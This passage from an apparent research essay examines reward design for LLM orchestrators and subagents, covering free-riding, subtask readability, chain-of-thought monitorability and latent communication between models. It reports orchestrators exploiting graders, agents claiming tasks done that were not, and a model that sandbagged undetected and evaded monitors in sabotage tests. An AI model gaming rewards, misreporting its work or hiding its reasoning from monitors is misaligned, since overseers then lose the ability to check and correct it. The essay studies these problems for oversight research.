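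A reward can score the content of a split. Zhang lists the correctness of the split among the possible targets of an orchestration reward, and describes methods in which a trained model grades each step. But the orchestrator may then exploit the grader, either by adding unnecessary steps to collect more reward or by learning to write subtasks that score well without helping a subagent. Kimi Team had a similar problem when their reward for creating subagents led the orchestrator to create subagents with nothing useful to do.

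The survey also lists free-riding as a common failure under a shared reward. A free-riding agent contributes almost nothing but receives the same credit as the rest.

### When one agent stops contributing

Free-riding is easier to study when all the agents are learning. In ReMA, a system from 2025, one agent plans and monitors the work, another does the reasoning, and they take turns. Both agents are the same model with different instructions. They both learn from a reward for the final answer, and every turn gets the same reward.

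Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that the reasoning agent often left its turn blank, or only summarised or copied what the planner had written. (The survey's author is a different Zhang.) To measure a turn's influence, they suppressed attention to it, so the model couldn't use that text, and compared the model's predictions for the next turn with and without the suppression. If the predictions hardly changed, the turn had little influence.

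Before training, both agents had considerable influence. During training with ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the score fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% afterward. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised the score to 75.6% and reduced the imbalance, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

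Part of the cause lies in how ReMA computes its updates. To avoid favouring long exchanges, it divides the contribution of each turn by the number of turns in the exchange:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{T} Z_t$$

where $Z_t$ is what turn $t$ would otherwise contribute to the gradient. Suppose two exchanges begin in the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four. If $Z_t$ is 1 in both, the short exchange reinforces its turn by 1/2 and the long one by 1/4. Exchanges with blank or copied turns were shorter early in training, so this rule reinforced them more strongly. Equal rewards did not lead to equal updates.

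When the answer is wrong, Zhang and colleagues' formula penalises short exchanges more than long ones, although they write that it penalises short ones less and so favours them in this case too. If $Z_t$ is −1, the short exchange gets −1/2 and the long one −1/4. The bias towards short exchanges therefore comes from the successful attempts, and its overall strength should depend on how often the agents succeed.

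Their fix, called Dr. MAMR, removes the division by the number of turns and adds a reward for influence. It estimates a turn's influence by hiding the turn and measuring how the probability of the next turn changes, then averaging the result over similar turns in other attempts. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards restarting when hiding the earlier work makes a right final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

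With the repair, both agents' influence grew during training. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single agent trained on the same kind of reward. Restoring the division by turns lowered the score on OlympiadBench, one of the harder benchmarks, from 52.3% to 47.9%, and removing the influence reward lowered it to 45.3%. Both parts of the repair therefore seem to help. But the influence reward doesn't select for readable turns, because an instruction in a private code can affect the next turn as much as one in plain English.

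This looks like the freedom in how a manager and a worker divide a task. The final answer is equally good whichever agent did the work, so a reward for the answer is the same even if one of them stays idle. ReMA makes it particularly easy for work to shift from one agent to the other because both use the same weights, so either can probably do what the other can.

But the experiments don't show that the different ways of sharing the work earned equal reward. The repaired system scored higher, which suggests that the idle agent was reducing ReMA's reward and that training had failed to find a better arrangement. Kimi Team likewise describe serial collapse as a local optimum, a solution that small changes don't improve although a better one exists. The division by turns is a further complication, since it pushes training towards short exchanges even when the final rewards are equal.

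Training ReMA from many random seeds, without the division by turns, could show whether the reward leaves the division of labour undetermined. If it does, the planner may do most of the work in some runs and the reasoning agent in others, with about the same score in each.

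## What an unrewarded subtask tells a human reader

None of the four delegation rewards scores whether a person can follow a subtask, yet the subtasks researchers have published are mostly easy to read. The recipient is probably part of the reason. A subagent that stays frozen while the orchestrator trains responds to English the way it learned to from human text, so the orchestrator has to write something close to ordinary English to get useful work out of it.

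### What a frozen recipient fixes

In the signalling game with three doors, freezing the worker would leave the manager only one of the six perfect codes. An orchestrator writing in English to a frozen subagent has more choice, because many sentences get the same response. Let $f(m)$ be what the subagent does in response to message $m$, and let $h(m)$ be what a person reading $m$ would expect it to do. Training on human text makes $f$ and $h$ agree for most ordinary sentences, but the outcome reward depends on the message only through $f(m)$, even where the two differ. Freezing the subagent also gives the orchestrator no incentive to explain itself.

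If the subagent trains too, $f$ can change as well, as it did for the word "swordman" in MiniRTS.

Suppose a user asks whether rents or wages in a city rose faster between 2015 and 2025, and the orchestrator gets a reward of 1 for the right answer. It has two frozen subagents and could split the work in any of these ways:

| Split | One subagent's task | The other subagent's task |
|---|---|---|
| By subject | Find the average rent in 2015 and in 2025 | Find the average wage in 2015 and in 2025 |
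| Crossed | Find the average rent in 2015 and the average wage in 2025 | Find the average wage in 2015 and the average rent in 2025 |
| Misworded | Find the cost of living in 2015 and in 2025 | Find the average wage in 2015 and in 2025 |

Suppose the subagent responds to "cost of living" by looking up average rents, perhaps because the first pages it finds use rent as their main example. All three splits then produce the same four numbers from the same four searches. Monthly rents rose from 1,000 to 1,500 and monthly wages from 3,000 to 3,300, so the orchestrator answers "rents" and earns a reward of 1 with each split.

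### Understandable, accurate, revealing

A human reader can easily understand all of these subtasks, even the crossed ones, which are odd.

A subtask may not describe what the subagent did. Given "Find the cost of living", the subagent looked up rents, and a reader can discover this only by comparing the subtask with a record of the subagent's work. Even a well-worded subtask may not match that record. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that agents frequently describe a task as successfully completed without having carried out the required action.

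A reader may also want to know the orchestrator's plan, which even the split by subject doesn't fully reveal. The orchestrator might compare percentages (50% for rents and 10% for wages) or amounts (500 and 300). Both comparisons give "rents" here, but they could give different answers for another city. The crossed split reveals even less to someone who sees only one of its subtasks, since neither subtask alone suggests that the question is about growth.

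### Checking a task part by part

These differences matter for factored cognition, a proposal for overseeing work that is too hard for one person to check as a whole. People split the work into small questions, and each person answers or checks one without having to understand the rest. If an orchestrator has already split the task, its subtasks look like convenient parts to check.

For this to work, each part has to be correct, and the correct parts have to combine into a correct answer. A person who designs the split can explain why they do. With a trained orchestrator, that explanation is in the plan, which may not be visible from the subtasks. In the crossed split, two people could confirm all four numbers without anyone examining the comparison that produced the answer.

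Misworded subtasks cause trouble even within a single part. A checker who sees "Find the cost of living in 2015 and in 2025" will probably look for a price index and reject the rents, although the orchestrator used them correctly. It is worse if the subagent does return a price index, because the checker will approve it, the orchestrator will treat it as rent, and the final answer may be wrong although every part passed.

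Such subtasks can do harm even when they are rare. If each subtask has a 1 in 20 chance of misleading its reader, independently of the others, a task with 20 subtasks has a probability of $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, of containing at least one misleading subtask.

### Does outcome training make text harder to read?

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to testing the underdetermination argument on wording. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured records of events into English sentences. Each event had two wordings that counted as correct, such as one with the optional word "that" and one without it.

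The reward didn't favour either wording, so when the researchers penalised neither length nor movement away from the starting model, the share of short wordings ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. With any length penalty, even a small one, every run settled on the short wording.

The model also dropped "that" from phrases it had not trained on, such as "sure that" and "so that", though the habit spread to only one of four unrelated constructions. People tend to keep "that" when the words after it are harder to predict. The experiment used only three seeds per setting, and a missing "that" rarely confuses anyone, so the result is better evidence that wording is underdetermined than that training makes text unreadable.

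Clark and colleagues compared writing samples from larger models with human writing. All nine of the frontier and near-frontier models they tested used rare word combinations more often than human writers did, and more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one ("the function swallows the error"). Earlier experiments had linked both features to slower or more difficult reading. In the Olmo family, which has public versions from several stages of training, the instruction-trained model used more rare combinations than the base model, and the reasoning model used more still. However, Claude Opus 5.5 used difficult features less than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, so newer models aren't necessarily harder to read. The models also differ in many ways besides outcome training, which makes the cause hard to identify.

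Pressure to shorten reasoning seems to harm readability more than the outcome reward alone does. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) describes a training phase that rewarded short reasoning and produced a telegraphic style, with fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd". This style mostly disappeared in the next phase, which aimed at accuracy.

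The reward can also leave the choice of language open. The model in *Logic-RL* (2025) frequently used Chinese in its reasoning although its training data was entirely in English. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which a small model trained only for accuracy stopped keeping to the intended language altogether. An extra reward for consistency fixed this without lowering accuracy, so the model could have reasoned readably and been just as accurate, but the accuracy reward alone didn't train it to do so.

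The best evidence against a general decline comes from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), which scored the reasoning of five models on hard problems they had solved. Average legibility, or whether a person could follow the text, ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%. Average coverage, or whether the text contained every step needed to reach the answer, ranged from 95.3% to 99.4%. All five models had undergone extensive training after pretraining, so if outcome rewards reliably ruined text, some scores should have been much lower.

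But the scores came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may find text easier to follow than people do. DeepSeek-R1, one of the five, scored 99.2% for legibility. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed R1's reasoning to 25 people, who gave it 3.46 out of 5 for whether they could follow each step without confusion. Another 25 people gave summaries of the same reasoning 4.54. The two studies used different problems, and Emmons and colleagues deliberately didn't penalise long-winded text. These differences may explain much of the gap between the model's and people's ratings of R1's reasoning, but a near-perfect score from a model still shouldn't be taken as evidence that people would find the text almost perfectly clear.

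The results support the weaker conclusion of the underdetermination argument, that outcome rewards don't reliably keep text readable. Some common additions to the reward, particularly length penalties, tend to make text harder to read. The results don't show that a right-answer reward on its own steadily makes text harder for people to read.

### How far reasoning resembles a message

Most of these measurements concern text that a model writes before its own answer and then uses with the whole problem still in its context. A subagent usually starts with only the orchestrator's message, so an orchestrator that leaves out the name of the city will probably get a useless reply and a lower reward. A subtask for a frozen subagent therefore has to be clearer, at least to the subagent, than a private note. I expect the findings on reasoning to overstate how quickly such subtasks would decay. They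 apply more closely when the orchestrator delegates to a copy of itself and the two train together.

A subtask tells a reader less about the orchestrator's reasons than its written reasoning does. Reasoning has to contain some of the steps that lead to an answer, at least on problems too hard to solve without writing anything down, while a subtask only has to contain an instruction. For example, "Find the average rent in 2015" works just as well without mentioning the comparison it is for.

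In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether a second model could use a reasoning model's reasoning. They cut off 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 models at different points and gave the partial texts to two small models, which had to finish the problems. The score was the small model's average accuracy across all the cut-off points.

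More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. But the four most accurate models ranked 11th, 9th, 1st and 3rd out of 12 for usefulness, so a highly accurate model can still write reasoning that others can use. Longer reasoning was generally more useful (a correlation of 0.68), which again suggests that shortening reasoning makes it less useful. The comparison covers finished models that differ in many ways, so it can't show what outcome training did to any of them.

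In September 2026, a decline in a different quality, monitorability, drew wide attention. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors in sabotage tasks.

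The system card, quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines the decrease in terms of how much Astra's reasoning reveals about its misbehaviour. Clear text can score badly on that measure if it leaves out the misbehaviour, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning is hard for a person to understand. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and its findings so far come largely from tests that told the model to evade the monitors.

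OpenAI's overview doesn't attribute the decrease to outcome rewards, and the architecture may also have contributed. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run their internal state through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing anything. The safety experts in Fortune's report worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, not necessarily that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

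### Messages without words

A message that only has to work on another model doesn't have to consist of words. In latent communication, one model passes its internal numbers directly to another. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, Interlat, in which one model plans and another acts.

The planner first writes a plan in words. It computes each word from a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, and Interlat sends the acting model these lists instead of the words. The acting model learns to use them from examples of good behaviour. A further training term pulls the model's predictions towards those it would make if it had read the written plan.

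On simulated household tasks of the kind seen in training, an acting model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 70.5% of the time with hidden states, compared with 67.1% for one trained on full written plans. When Du and colleagues replaced the hidden states with ones from an unrelated task, success fell to 61.4%, so the content of the message mattered. On a set of mathematics problems, written plans did slightly better overall (38.4% against 36.9%), but hidden states did slightly better on the hardest ones.

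The researchers then trained a planner to send far fewer hidden states, as few as eight, which made communication up to 24 times faster. They kept the acting model frozen during this stage, which kept the meaning of the messages stable. But the acting model had already learned to read hidden states, so no person could look up that meaning. Freezing the recipient protects human language only if the recipient learned to read human language. In the first version a person could at least read the plan that went with the hidden states, but the compressed version produces no written plan.

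The attraction is partly capacity. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 such methods, estimates that one token can convey at most about 15 to 17 bits, while one hidden state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000. But most of that capacity may hold nothing the recipient needs, and a 15-token sentence is enough to ask for a city's average rent.

Zhou and colleagues make a more principled case against communicating in words. A model can write the same sentence from many different internal states, so the recipient can't recover the sender's state from the text, and they argue that the errors build up over repeated exchanges. But a subagent rarely needs the orchestrator's whole state to know what to do, and people delegate successfully under the same restriction.

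According to Liu, latent messages tend to be the better choice when the two models are tightly coupled, their internal representations match, the user doesn't need to see the message, and speed is essential. An orchestrator that sends work to copies of itself under a time limit could easily meet all four conditions. In that setting, rewarding speed breaks the tie between words and numbers in favor of numbers, unless someone also puts a value on being able to read the messages.

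### Rewarding readable subtasks

The easiest remedy is to score the text with a fixed rule. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, and a designer could apply the same rule to subtasks. This would prevent an unwanted switch to Chinese but would not fix the crossed or misworded splits, which are entirely in English.

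Human judges could consider more than the language, but training produces a lot of text. With 1,000 questions, four attempts at each and five subtasks per attempt, there are 20,000 subtasks, which would take about 333 hours to judge at one minute each. A language model can do this much faster, and the judge that Emmons and colleagues used detected when they encoded reasoning, rewrote it in an invented language or removed important steps.

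The main objection, which applies to both kinds of judge, is that a score for clarity may reward subtasks that only appear clear. "Find the cost of living in 2015 and in 2025" is a clear sentence, and a judge who sees only the text has no reason to mark it down. If it gets the same score as "Find the average rent in 2015 and in 2025", the two remain tied, and if the judge prefers it, the new reward favors the misleading subtask.

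There is some evidence that people and models are poor at spotting this. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated explanations of how a model's behaviour changed as it learned the board game Diplomacy. Three experts gave high ratings to the explanations written by a language model. The researchers then tested whether each explanation helped other models distinguish text from early and late in training, and only 3 of the 14 did. In a further test with people, even some explanations that had seemed interesting and helpful were worse than useless. These explanations were about training rather than subtasks, but any clarity score could likewise be high for an explanation that doesn't help someone make predictions.

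Existing reward models, which learn to score answers from people's preferences, wouldn't solve the problem. Roytburg and colleagues found that these models' scores had almost no correlation with how useful a piece of reasoning was to a weaker model.

Another approach is to base the reward on whether other recipients can use the text. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reasoning that a smaller, frozen model could finish. They cut the reasoning off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and added a reward if the smaller model reached the right answer from there. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 14.8%, compared with 11.6% when they rewarded only the model's own answers. The extra reward requires another model run for every attempt, though in this case the model needed fewer training steps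 to reach a given accuracy.

An orchestrator could be trained with several different subagents in the same way. Suppose one subagent looks up rents 80% of the time when asked for the "cost of living", and another does so only 30% of the time. If the orchestrator is paired with each equally often, the phrase works 55% of the time, and training should favour "average rent" if that phrase works more often.

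The weakness of this method is that models may share a misreading that people don't. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on similar models can have the same vulnerabilities. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, two different small models ranked the 12 writers in nearly the same order. This agreement makes the measure reliable, but it also suggests that a second model may add less independent judgement than it seems to. What helps a model can also differ from what helps a person. When Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned four models on different kinds of reasoning text, R1's reasoning gave the best results for three of them, but people rated it the least interpretable.

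A stricter test is to have a person, or a model from a different family, carry out the subtask exactly as written and compare the result with the subagent's. This would catch the misworded split, because the person would return a price index while the subagent returned rents. But if each subtask takes a person 15 minutes, checking 1% of the 20,000 would take 50 hours, so the test is more practical as an occasional audit than as a reward for every attempt.

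The test is least reliable on difficult subtasks, where oversight matters most, because a person may fail at them even if the wording is perfect. Roytburg and colleagues met a related problem when they asked small models to spot errors in other models' reasoning. On mathematics, the more usable reasoning was also much easier to check. On graduate-level science questions, this advantage vanished once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the small models didn't know the relevant facts.

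Carrying out the subtasks also doesn't reveal the plan. The crossed split would pass this test, since anyone can look up a rent and a wage. A designer could ask the orchestrator to write its reasons next to each subtask, but an outcome reward doesn't favour true reasons over false ones. *TRACE* (2026) summarises earlier work in which reasoning models that had used a hint to find the answer mentioned the hint less than half the time.

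It's more informative to change what the subagents return and see what the orchestrator does. If its stated method is to compare percentages, we can have the subagents return that rents rose from 1,000 to 1,500 and wages from 3,000 to 3,600. Rents have then risen more in percentage terms (50% against 20%), but wages have risen more in money (600 against 500). An orchestrator that compares percentages should still answer "rents", while one that compares amounts will answer "wages".
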